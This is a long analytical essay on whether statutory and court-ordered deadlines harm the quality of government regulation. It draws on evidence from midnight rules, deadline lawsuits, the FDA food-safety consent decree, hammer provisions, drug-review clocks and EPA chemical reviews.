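Noon on Inauguration Day is a hard deadline for outgoing officials, who can't issue anything afterward, so agencies hurry to finish rules before then. Susan Dudley calculated that regulatory activity in the quarter after the 2000 election was 51% higher than in the same quarter of the previous three years. OIRA gets no extra staff to review these "midnight" rules. McLaughlin and Ellig, citing McLaughlin's earlier work, report that OIRA reviewed them about 25 days faster than other rules between 1994 and 2009.

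In 2008, President Bush's chief of staff tried to prevent the rush by telling agencies to propose by June 1 any rule they wanted to finish before the president left office. McLaughlin and Ellig examined rules that cleared OIRA after that date and became final between the election and the inauguration. The six prescriptive ones averaged 26.2 points out of 60, compared with 34 for the other prescriptive rules. OIRA had not reviewed the midnight proposals any faster that year, so the lower scores probably reflect weaker work in the agencies.

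*Regulating at Midnight*, a later article in The Regulatory Review by Ellig, McLaughlin and John Morrall, refines this result with more years of scores. It reports that midnight rules as a whole scored only slightly lower than other rules, a difference that could be due to chance. But midnight rules proposed after June 1 and then rushed out had significantly weaker analysis, and agencies used that analysis less. Rules proposed after June 1 but left for the Obama administration to finish also scored lower on use of analysis.

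Poor analysis was concentrated in rules that started late and still had to meet the final date. Finishing near that date was not by itself associated with poor analysis. This pattern may be the best evidence in the Report Card data that haste does harm, because the calendar set the final date regardless of the rule. The evidence is imperfect, because a rule that missed the June date may already have had problems.

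The June date was itself a deadline, and McLaughlin and Ellig suggest that it may have improved the analysis of other rules by making agencies finish their proposals before the rush. If so, this government deadline worked like the spaced deadlines in Ariely and Wertenbroch's classroom study, though here too nobody knows how the same rules would have turned out without the deadline.

### Does a better analysis survive in court?

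*Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) tested whether rules with more thorough analyses were more likely to survive lawsuits. If they were, the scores would be measuring something that matters outside the Mercatus Center. The study covered 126 major prescriptive rules proposed between 2008 and 2013, and checked whether a court had later struck down any section of the federal code that each rule had added or changed. Courts had done so for 23 of the rules, or 18%.

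The quality of the analysis predicted the outcome in court only when the agency had explained how it used the analysis in its decisions, which agencies did for 53 of the rules. For those rules, each extra point on a 20-point quality scale was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance that a court would strike down at least part of the rule. When the analysis was very poor (five points or fewer), the rule was more likely to be struck down if the agency explained how it used the analysis than if it didn't, presumably because the explanation led judges to read it.

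An agency rushing to meet a deadline might conclude that it should keep quiet about a weak analysis. That would make legal sense, but it would be bad for everyone else because readers of the rule could no longer tell what the decision was based on.

Carrigan and colleagues included deadlines among their variables and found that rules with statutory deadlines were *less* likely to lose in court, though they had expected deadlines to make rules more vulnerable. Court-ordered deadlines made no detectable difference. Their explanation for the first result is that statutory deadlines tend to come with tight, specific instructions from Congress, which leave opponents less to argue about. The study counts rules that nobody sued over as having survived, so the result could also mean that rules with statutory deadlines attracted fewer lawsuits.

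The statistics are also fragile, because the full model has 25 explanatory terms and only 23 rules that lost in court, far too few to be confident about any one term. The reported results are similar without the control variables, which supports the main finding about the quality of analysis but not the result for deadlines, since deadlines were among the controls. The study does rule out a large and obvious tendency for judges to throw out rules because they had a statutory deadline.

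### Who has found the same

The Mercatus Center favours markets and is generally sceptical of regulation, so its researchers had a stake in showing that agencies regulate without thinking hard enough. That doesn't make the scores wrong. The homeland security result embarrassed a Republican administration, and Mercatus researchers themselves pointed out that transfer rules accounted for the apparent effect of deadlines in 2008. But the scoring rewards a particular kind of document. The legal scholar Amy Sinden has criticised "false formality", in which an agency presents pages of figures but neglects important benefits that it can't quantify. Ellig and Fike reply that the readers gave partial credit for qualitative evidence, and that questions such as whether the agency had shown cause and effect matter regardless of the number of figures. Their reply is fair, but an agency could still write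 an excellent safety rule and a mediocre economic analysis of it.

People with very different politics agree that agencies often miss deadlines. Atherley, writing for a think tank with a different outlook, cites a finding by Public Citizen, a liberal advocacy group, that agencies had missed the date for 78% of the required actions in 159 rules with statutory deadlines in 2011. The finding on procedure also has independent support, since Gersen and O'Connell found the link between deadlines and interim final rules without using anyone's scores.

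The findings on the quality of the analysis have less independent support. Porat reports that Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall scored about a decade of EPA analyses on their own scale and found that quality rose with the time the agency and OIRA had to work on a rule. Their scores are separate from the Mercatus scores, but Morrall is also affiliated with Mercatus. Carrigan and Xie work at George Washington University, but they used the Mercatus scores.

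Carrigan and colleagues' data may allow a better test, which is to compare the scores of rules with and without deadlines. About 38 of the 126 rules had statutory deadlines and about 25 had court-ordered ones. All 126 are prescriptive, so transfer rules can't distort the comparison as they did in 2008. The study uses the scores to predict what courts did and doesn't report whether rules with deadlines scored lower. The comparison would still show only an association, because Congress chose which rules got statutory deadlines.

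Such a finding would also apply only to the quality of agencies' analyses in the United States. Ellig and Fike note that evaluations of the European Commission's impact assessments have found similar weaknesses, but those evaluations don't show whether deadlines caused them. An agency's analysis also contains only its economists' predictions of what a rule will do. As McLaughlin and Ellig acknowledge, finding out whether hurried rules protect people less well would require measuring the rules' effects years later.

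## Lawsuits and automatic penalties for missed deadlines

An agency that misses a statutory deadline often faces no penalty until somebody sues. The lawsuit then leads to a second deadline, which may be more realistic because the agency has input into it. Congress can also write a penalty into the statute so that no lawsuit is needed. The method of enforcement affects how much time officials actually have, and so how good a rule they can write.

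### From the missed date to the new one

People usually sue over missed deadlines under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, which allows suits only by those harmed by the delay. Environmental laws often let more people sue. GAO's *Environmental Litigation* (2014) lists seven that allow citizens to sue the EPA over an overdue rule, including the Clean Air Act, under which "any person" may do so. Congress cannot sue in practice, as Atherley points out, so there may be nobody to enforce a deadline if missing it harms no one in particular.

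Under the environmental laws, the plaintiff generally has to send the EPA a notice that identifies the neglected duty and then wait 60 days before suing. The two sides may then have little to argue about except the new date. Officials told GAO that they often settle because the government is very unlikely to win. A settlement agreement can pause the lawsuit, and the plaintiff can ask to resume it if the agency breaks the terms. A consent decree is stronger, because a judge enters it as a court order and can hold the agency in contempt for disobeying it. If the two sides can't agree, the judge sets the date.

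All this can take years, especially without a statutory deadline. In 1993, a union and Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for an emergency limit on workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, which is dangerous to inhale. OSHA refused but began an ordinary rulemaking, which stalled. Atherley recounts that a lawsuit in 1997 failed and another in 2002 succeeded. The resulting settlement required a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by February 2006, and OSHA met both dates. The court's intervention ended nearly a decade of delay but still gave the agency more than three years to write the rule.

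### Which duties a court will enforce

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups asked the courts to make the Bureau of Land Management do more to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must identify a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. Issuing a rule by a statutory date is such an action, but pursuing a general goal by whatever means the agency thinks best is not.

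Whether a suit succeeds therefore depends heavily on the wording of the statute. The Congressional Research Service describes a suit over the overfishing of river herring that failed because the statute said only that the government "may" write a plan. Another suit failed even though the Interior Department had spent more than six years reviewing its environmental procedures after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The law required the department to review the procedures but did not clearly require it to finish the review.

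A first rule is easier to enforce than a revision. A court could enforce a statute that told an agency to publish a test for AI models by June, but a vague instruction to keep the test up to date would be harder to enforce. Courts do sometimes find a continuing duty to update a rule. For example, a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to update its 2001 standards for lead dust after eight years of inaction on a petition. But recurring deadlines are safer. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years and many of its standards for toxic emissions every eight.

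### Whether a court must order the overdue rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts "shall" compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Appeals courts disagree about what this means when an agency has missed a statutory deadline.

In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, held that a court must order an agency to act when it misses a deadline set by statute. The Interior Department was late in designating habitat for an endangered minnow and blamed a backlog caused by a 13-month spending freeze that Congress had imposed. The court ordered the department to act anyway, because the word "shall" made action mandatory whatever the reason for the delay.

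The District of Columbia Circuit, which hears many cases against federal agencies, weighs several factors instead. It uses the TRAC test, named after a 1984 case about telephone charges, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*. The court considers:

- whether the time taken is reasonable;
- any timetable that Congress has given;
- whether human health and welfare are at stake, since delay is then less tolerable;
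- how speeding up this task would affect more important or competing work;
- what interests the delay harms, and how badly;
- any bad faith by the agency, although the plaintiff doesn't have to prove it.

The length of the delay usually matters most, but rulings are hard to predict. The TRAC court excused a five-year delay after the agency promised it was moving quickly. In another case, a court ruled that three years was too long for a rule on ethylene oxide, because the gas put workers' lives at risk.

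In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admitted that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day limit for deciding on generic drug applications. The District of Columbia Circuit still refused to order a decision on the plaintiff's application. The FDA was late with all such applications, so an order would have moved one company to the front of the queue and everyone else back a place.

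Under the TRAC test, an agency can argue that issuing a rule quickly would damage its other work. Under the stricter approach, that argument doesn't excuse the missed deadline, but it may influence the new date. Wu notes that courts can give an agency more time if it is acting in good faith and cannot possibly comply. The two approaches may therefore differ less in practice than in doctrine.

### The overdue food-safety rules

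The argument about quality was central to *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg* (2013), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required the FDA to write rules in seven areas, most of them within 18 months. Two advocacy groups sued in August 2012, after the deadlines had passed.

The FDA admitted it was late, but argued that the rules were new and complicated and had to work together. It also needed the same few scientists, economists and lawyers for all of them at once, so it had started with the four rules it considered most useful to public health and put three others in a second wave. It asked the court to apply the TRAC test and warned that rushed rules would not make food safer.

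Judge Phyllis Hamilton refused to apply the test because Congress had set specific dates, and declared that the FDA had broken the law. But she did not think an order had to follow automatically. Under her circuit's precedents, she had to ask whether one was necessary to achieve the statute's purpose. She concluded that neither endless delay nor "insufficiently considered" rules would serve food safety, so she told the parties to negotiate a schedule and warned them that "any decision by the court will necessarily be arbitrary".

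The FDA and the plaintiffs could not agree on deadlines. For the rule on accrediting outside food-safety auditors, for example, the FDA suggested finishing in "roughly" the summer of 2015, while the plaintiffs wanted December 31, 2013, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Won't Set Specific FSMA Deadlines Despite Court Order*. The plaintiffs later proposed May 1, 2014, for all the final rules.

In June 2013, Hamilton rejected both sides' schedules and ordered the FDA to publish the final rules by June 30, 2015. She found the FDA's "target timeframes" too loose to enforce and the plaintiffs' date too restrictive, partly because it could have cut short public comment, as Goetz (2013) reported in *FDA Must Complete FSMA Rules by Mid-2015, Judge Says*. The order required the FDA to propose the remaining rules by November 30, 2013, and close comments by March 31, 2014. She refused the plaintiffs'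 request to eliminate the White House's review of the rules because she found no evidence that the White House was using it to cause undue delay, according to FDA Law Blog's *Court Rejects FDA's "Target Timeframes" for FSMA Regulations*.

The FDA said it needed until at least the second half of 2017 for the rule on intentional contamination of food. Food Safety Magazine reported that the court refused in August 2013 to suspend the order during an appeal. The appeals court also refused, but allowed 16 extra days to make up for that autumn's government shutdown, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin.

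In early 2014, the parties agreed to a consent decree that set separate deadlines for different rules. The National Law Review listed the deadlines, which the FDA could ask to change if it showed good cause.

| Rule | Date in the 2011 law | Date in the consent decree |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive controls for food | July 2012 | August 30, 2015 |
| Checks on foreign suppliers | January 2012 | October 31, 2015 |
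| Produce safety | Proposal by January 2012; final rule within a year after comments closed | October 31, 2015 |
| Accreditation of outside auditors | July 2012 | October 31, 2015 |
| Sanitary transport | July 2012 | March 31, 2016 |
| Intentional contamination | July 2012 | May 31, 2016 |

The settlement also removed the March 2014 limit on public comment, as Food Quality & Safety reported in *The New Schedule for FSMA Rules*. In September 2014, the FDA published revised versions of four proposals and asked for comments again, which the original order would have made very difficult.

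The FDA published the final rules between September 2015 and May 2016, close to the agreed schedule. The rule on intentional contamination appeared more than a year before the earliest date the FDA had said it could manage. This suggests the FDA's estimate included some slack, although the agency may also have cut work it wanted to do.

At least one important part of the rules did not last. The produce rule of 2015 required farms to test water used on growing crops against numerical limits for *E. coli* bacteria. Growers complained that the requirements were too complicated, and the FDA postponed the compliance dates. In 2024, it replaced the testing requirements for most crops with a broader assessment of each farm's water and the risks around it. The deadline may not have caused the problem, since the FDA had almost five years and might have chosen the same test with more time. But replacing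 the requirements took almost nine years, far longer than the four-year limit in the earlier worked example.

In this case, the statutory deadlines were too short, and the FDA's own targets were too loose to constrain it. The deadline that got the rules issued was negotiated before a judge, after the agency had done much of the drafting, and it left time for a second round of comments.

### Do outside groups set the agency's priorities?

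Critics of deadline suits, such as the policy analyst William Yeatman, argue that the suits let outside groups decide what an agency works on. An advocacy group sues over an overdue rule, the agency settles, and officials then have to put that rule ahead of others that they or the public may consider more urgent. Some members of Congress also worried that the EPA was committing itself to major new rules in negotiations that excluded the affected companies.

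GAO examined these complaints and counted 32 major rules that the EPA issued under all its laws between May 31, 2008, and June 1, 2013. Nine followed settlements of deadline suits, five followed court orders in deadline suits that did not settle, and 18 were unrelated to deadline suits. The nine rules came from seven settlements, all under the Clean Air Act.

The seven settlements set schedules but did not fix the content of any final rule, and five allowed the EPA to decide that no new or revised rule was needed. This reflects a Justice Department policy, dating from 1986, that restricts settlements requiring an agency to do what the law leaves to its discretion. Officials knew of only one exception for the EPA, a 2008 settlement in which it promised to carry out two studies of disease linked to polluted water.

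The settlements also gave the EPA extra time. The agency signed them between about ten months and more than 23 years after the statutory deadlines had passed, and later negotiated extensions to five of the seven. Extensions delayed the final date for one rule on stationary engines by 32 months.

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to invite public comments on draft settlements, but there is little sign that the comments made a difference. The EPA received between one and 19 comments on six of the seven drafts and none on the other, and decided that no comment gave it a reason to withdraw. The other six environmental laws don't require the EPA to invite comments.

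GAO's method was well suited to testing whether settlements dictate the content of rules, because its staff could read the settlements. The written terms left the EPA free to decide that content, though GAO would not have found any unwritten understanding. The method was much weaker for testing how lawsuits affected the EPA's priorities, because nobody could observe what the agency would have worked on without them. GAO relied on interviews with officials for its finding that this effect was "limited", and on EPA officials to identify which rules had followed settlements, because no database linked the two.

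Those officials said that deadline suits affected the timing and order of rules but not which rules the agency issued. By October 2014, the EPA had completed 28 reviews of its standards for toxic air pollutants, 27 of them after deadline suits. Another 57 reviews were overdue, and most of the resources for this work were going to a single 2011 settlement that covered 27 standards. With a backlog that large, the order of work decides which hazards go without a fresh review for years, so the officials conceded much of the critics' point when they said that suits affect the order.

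But the statutory dates achieved little on their own, since 27 of the 28 completed reviews followed a lawsuit. Congress had required all of these reviews, so the plaintiffs were choosing among the EPA's existing duties. The critics are probably right that lawsuits reorder an agency's work, but whether the new order is worse depends on what the agency would have chosen, which can't be determined from GAO's study.

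### What punctuality says about quality

Atherley found that agencies met 80% of just under 600 court-set deadlines, but more than 500 of those deadlines applied to the EPA and the Interior Department. The Interior Department's deadlines mostly concerned petitions to protect endangered species, so they are not typical of deadlines for safety rules. Success rates also varied widely. The EPA's air office met 90% of its 179 court-set deadlines, while the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration met 46% of its 26. An agency that rarely writes rules under court supervision might do much worse than the average.

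The higher rate could have causes other than fear of the judge. The agency often helps choose the new date, it may already have drafted much of the rule, and the group that sued monitors its progress. Atherley also used the due dates that agencies reported in the most recent entry for each rule, so a deadline that a court had extended could count as met.

The 80% figure is good evidence that agencies take judges' dates seriously, but none of this measures the quality of the rules. A court can't require good work in the same order, so someone who thinks the finished rule is bad has to bring a separate lawsuit. The findings of Porat and of Carrigan and colleagues on court-ordered dates don't settle the question of quality either.

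### Hammer provisions

A hammer provision specifies what happens if the agency is late, so no one has to sue. In one case, Congress withheld part of the budget of certain Transportation Department offices until the department issued a final rule. More often, a default takes the place of the missing rule, and the choice of default determines who wants the agency to hurry.

The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 included bans that would take effect if the EPA did not act in time. Wu explains that the law would prohibit the disposal of certain hazardous wastes on land unless the EPA decided within 32 months that the ban was not needed to protect people and the environment. A similar clause would prohibit injecting certain wastes into deep wells if the EPA had not issued rules within 45 months. Companies that produced or handled the waste therefore had a strong reason to want the rules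 on time, whereas they can carry on as before when an agency misses an ordinary deadline.

The hammer got the EPA to issue the main land disposal rules in stages between 1986 and 1990, mostly on schedule, although the agency left some wastes for a later stage. The rules banned companies from burying untreated waste, but the EPA postponed the ban for many wastes because the country did not have enough treatment plants, and a deadline for writing rules could not fix that shortage. Some of the technical standards were also not good enough. In 1992, an appeals court struck down parts of the last major rule, partly because the EPA had let companies dilute some wastes without dealing properly with the toxic substances in them.

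The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, the 1990 law on food labels, had a milder default. If the FDA missed its deadline of November 8, 1992, its own proposed rules would become final. The deadline passed while the health and agriculture departments argued over the label, and the proposals became final. President George H. W. Bush settled the dispute in December, and in January 1993 the FDA published new final rules, which replaced the proposals before companies had to comply.

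Those rules created the "Nutrition Facts" panel, which the FDA did not thoroughly overhaul until 2016. The panel may have lasted because its design was good, or because changing the label on almost every packaged food was too expensive to do often, which would be lock-in. Either way, the law made the FDA publish a complete proposal well before the final date, so even the default was a text that specialists had written and the public had seen.

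The Congressional Research Service concludes that automatic penalties, or "hammers", are fairly effective at speeding agencies up but can distort an agency's other work. It describes a case study in which officials neglected other duties, left decisions to more junior staff and had arguably "inadequate time to resolve certain scientific issues". The theory of deadlines predicts these problems, and a harsher penalty should make them worse.

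Still, unlike an ordinary deadline, a strict default protects the public while the agency is late. If a law barred companies from releasing a certain kind of AI model until a regulator had approved a way to test it, a delay would cost the companies money but would not expose anyone to the untested model. The regulator could then safely take longer over the test. But the companies would press it to approve a test quickly, and it might give in and accept a weak one.

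### Rewarding agencies that finish on time

Lawsuits and automatic penalties punish agencies for missing deadlines. Wu proposes that Congress instead reward agencies that meet them, by making it harder for opponents to challenge the substance of their rules in court. The statute could bar review of whether a rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test of whether an agency reasoned properly. It could also limit judges to checking a few specified factors. If the agency was late, the normal standard would apply.

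The argument starts with an overstretched agency, which can take staff from other important work, miss the date and risk a deadline suit, or publish a poorly supported rule on time and risk losing in court. Ordinary deadlines make all three options worse without making the work easier. Lighter judicial review would let the agency issue a "second-best" rule quickly when Congress really thinks speed matters more than perfection.

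Wu considers this most suitable for emergencies in which the agency is short of resources and broadly agrees with Congress about what to do. It may never be suitable if the two strongly disagree, since an agency that dislikes a law could publish a weak rule on time and face less scrutiny for it. Wu thinks a long deadline with a penalty works better for an agency that is simply avoiding its duties.

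The main risk, as Wu acknowledges, is that agencies will make worse choices if they don't expect a judge to examine them. Other checks would remain, including White House review of significant rules, and courts would generally still stop an agency from exceeding its legal powers. But those checks may not catch a badly designed test or a threshold that nobody can justify. The reward also depends only on when the agency issues the rule, so it gives the agency no reason to improve a second-best rule later.

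## Safety reviews against a clock: drugs, chemicals and patents

Officials who review products under a deadline have the same time limit for each one, so researchers can compare hundreds of decisions and see how the products turned out. The FDA's review of new medicines is the best-measured example, and probably the closest parallel to a fixed period for testing an AI model.

### The American drug-review clock

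Until the early 1990s, the FDA had no effective time limit for reviewing a new drug. Critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress and the industry. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use the money to hire more reviewers and aim to decide at least 90% of applications on time. From the date a company submitted its application, reviewers had six months for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. The 1997 renewal of the law cut the 12 months to 10.

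No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain that if the agency fell short, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in the fees that paid for its staff. The deadlines are therefore hard in practice. A review finished a day late counts against the FDA as much as one finished a year late, so the agency has less reason to hurry once the date has passed.

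### Approvals bunch before the date

Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still awaiting a decision. The numbers below are their estimated approval rates for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline.

| Month of review | No deadline (before 1993) | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
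|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Without a deadline, approvals did not peak in month 10 or month 12. Under the 12-month deadline, they peaked in month 12, and when the deadline moved to 10 months, a peak appeared in month 10. That shift is hard to explain except by the deadline. Priority drugs followed a similar pattern. Under the six-month deadline, their approval rate in month six was eight times the rate in month four, and by month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold.

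The table has a second bump in month 13 under the 10-month deadline, and priority drugs had one in month nine, probably because the FDA could extend its deadline by three months if a company submitted major new material late in the review. If so, some drugs that appear to have been approved without deadline pressure were also approved under it, which would blur any comparison between the two groups.

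### What happened to the drugs afterward

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first made that comparison in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label. Both estimates were very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.3 to 27.8 and 1.2 to 20.5.

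The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data, and he admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five black-box warnings. But he said the agency's own records were missing many too, and he released his raw data. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

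The correction didn't change the conclusion, but it showed that the conclusion was based on little data. Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so misclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reported that the rates became 20% and 9.7% when Carpenter added drugs approved up to 2007. The near-deadline group then had about twice the rate of problems, rather than three times.

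The 2012 paper used 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and adjusted for the disease each one treated, the year, priority status, the company's experience and how many drugs for the disease already existed. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for near-deadline drugs (roughly 1.2 to 9, based on the published standard errors), and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high (roughly 1.5 to 32). Near-deadline drugs also prompted about 70% more safety alerts. Any difference in how likely companies were to discontinue some doses or forms of these drugs was within the margin of error.

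Carpenter and colleagues suspect that rushing causes harm in the last stage of the review, when the FDA settles the label. The label says what the drug is for, how much to take and who should avoid it, so a hurried label can make a useful drug dangerous. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time to consult outside advisers and about rushing to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without deadlines. It was less clear whether this was particularly true of near-deadline drugs, because that result was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

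### Were the last-minute drugs the hard cases?

An easy application might take five months to review and a difficult one ten. If so, drugs approved just before the deadline would include more of the difficult ones, and would have more problems later even if reviewers had given every application the time it needed.

Some evidence suggests that slow reviews mark risky drugs. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many later safety events as others. More recently, AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported a study of newer drugs in which those with reviews longer than 400 days had their first safety action much sooner. Presumably those reviews took so long because the drugs were troublesome, and the extra time didn't make them safer than the rest.

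The statistical controls in the 2012 paper deal with only part of this problem, because two drugs for the same disease can differ greatly in how messy their trial results are. Carpenter and colleagues also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, but they could match only on what they had measured. A further comparison, with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, supported their finding. It offers limited reassurance, because reviews before 1993 were so slow that a drug approved within a year had gone through quickly and may have been an easy case.

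In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 paper had omitted obvious confounding factors and that its data contained clear errors. After they cleaned the data and added the missing factors, the link between time constraints and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

A separate study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onward. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The timing of approval predicted neither outcome. Priority drugs and drugs that already had a boxed warning were more likely to receive a new one, but few other factors were predictive, and the researchers concluded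 that reviewers probably couldn't have foreseen most of these problems.

The agency's staff had better records than outsiders, but they also had a reason to want this result. Their null finding isn't strong evidence, since 11 withdrawals are too few to rule out even a large effect. The two defences of the FDA are also in some tension. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, reviewers would have had no reason to spend longer on the drugs that later caused it. But both defences could be partly true, because a drug can be hard to review for reasons unrelated to the harm it eventually does.

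Downing and colleagues, who were not involved in the original dispute, followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. Near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Their measure was broader than the FDA's, since almost half the events were safety communications to doctors and the public, and only three were withdrawals. They also included biological products, which the FDA's study left out. These differences may explain why two studies of overlapping sets of drugs reached different answers.

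Drugs approved just before the deadline probably have more safety problems later, and twice as many is a more believable estimate than seven times as many. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from haste. A sharper test would compare these drugs with those approved just after the deadline, instead of grouping quick and very late approvals together. But few drugs are approved just after the deadline, because approvals bunch up before it.

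### December without a deadline

One way around the problem is to look at dates unrelated to any individual application. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected data on thousands of drug approvals from the United States, Europe and Asia since 1980. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

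Official deadlines can't explain this because they run from the date of each application, with targets of about 300 days in the United States and 210 in the European Union. No regulator in the study had a formal year-end quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work before a holiday.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, though the American part of that result is only weakly significant. In years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, the December drugs had even more adverse effects. The researchers found no sign that officials save their hardest cases for the end of the year. December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked, and had not been under review for longer.

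Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies were submitting weak applications in February, hoping for a careless decision ten months later. They found no excess of adverse effects among drugs whose official deadline fell in December, which makes this strategy unlikely. But if a December rush makes reviews worse, these drugs should have had at least somewhat more adverse effects, because the FDA was presumably more likely to decide on them that month. The estimates may be too noisy to show the difference.

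Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure. Widely used drugs collect more of them, though controlling for how widely Americans used each drug didn't change the results. Each report also records a suspected rather than proven link to the drug. The estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year from rushed reviews needs more caution, because it assumes that the rush caused the extra deaths in these reports.

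If the December pattern is real, regulators would still rush some decisions even without official deadlines. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators could cap the number of approvals in any month, or hold drugs approved in a busy period for a second look in January. Either would be less burdensome than lengthening every review.

### What patients gained from faster reviews

The median FDA review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law and 10.0 months from 2012 to 2024, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time* (2025). For someone with a fatal disease, waiting more than a year longer can mean the drug arrives too late. The deadlines don't explain the whole drop, since the fees paid for many more reviewers, and the staff of the FDA's drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005.

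In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues converted the value of earlier access to drugs into years of life and compared it with the most that patients could have lost from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. Their upper limit for the harm was about 56,000 life-years, and even their low estimate of the benefit was more than twice that. However, they left out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, including those given a stronger warning. They also inferred much of the benefit from what people spent on the drugs rather than measuring their health.

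Faster reviews have probably done more good than harm across the whole programme. Most of that benefit came from cutting reviews from more than two years to about one, so it doesn't justify the rush in the last weeks. In 2012, the FDA and the industry agreed to start the ten-month clock for the newest kinds of drug 60 days after submission, once the agency had checked that the application was complete. They also added a formal meeting late in the review. These changes delayed patients' access by two months at most and gave reviewers some extra time when they were most pressed.

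Much shorter reviews have been more controversial. In 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary launched a voucher scheme that promised decisions in one to two months for drugs that served national priorities. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*. The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, none of them since Makary left in May 2026. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme by November. The health department maintained that it was continuing, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The drugs that Downing and colleagues studied took a median of more than four years to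 show their first safety problem, so it is too early to know whether the quickest of these reviews missed anything.

### New chemicals: who bears the cost of a late review

American chemical law gives the EPA 90 days, which it can extend to 180, to review a new substance before a company starts making it. Its reviewers usually have much less data than FDA reviewers do. The law doesn't require companies to test a chemical before they submit it, and the GAO reported in 2005 that most submissions contained no test data. The EPA often has to estimate a new chemical's danger by comparing it with chemicals that have a similar structure.

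Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA had not acted within 90 days. Congress then changed the law so that the EPA must reach a finding on each new chemical's risk before production can begin. If the EPA is late, it must refund the company's fee and still finish the review.

GAO reported in 2023 that since 2017 the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within the required 90 days, and it blamed poor workforce planning for part of the delay. The delay now hurts the company, though, as it would under a strict hammer provision.

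In 2021, several EPA scientists complained that managers had pressed them to play down hazards to get overdue chemicals approved. The agency's inspector general later found that managers had retaliated against some of the scientists. Reviewers therefore need protection from pressure to approve when a late review keeps a product off the market.

### The first ten chemical risk evaluations

The 2016 law also required the EPA to reassess chemicals already in use, starting with ten that included asbestos and several common solvents. The agency had three years for each evaluation and could take six months more, so the final deadline was June 2020. It finished one on time, according to GAO. It completed the other nine by January 2021, in the last months of the first Trump administration.

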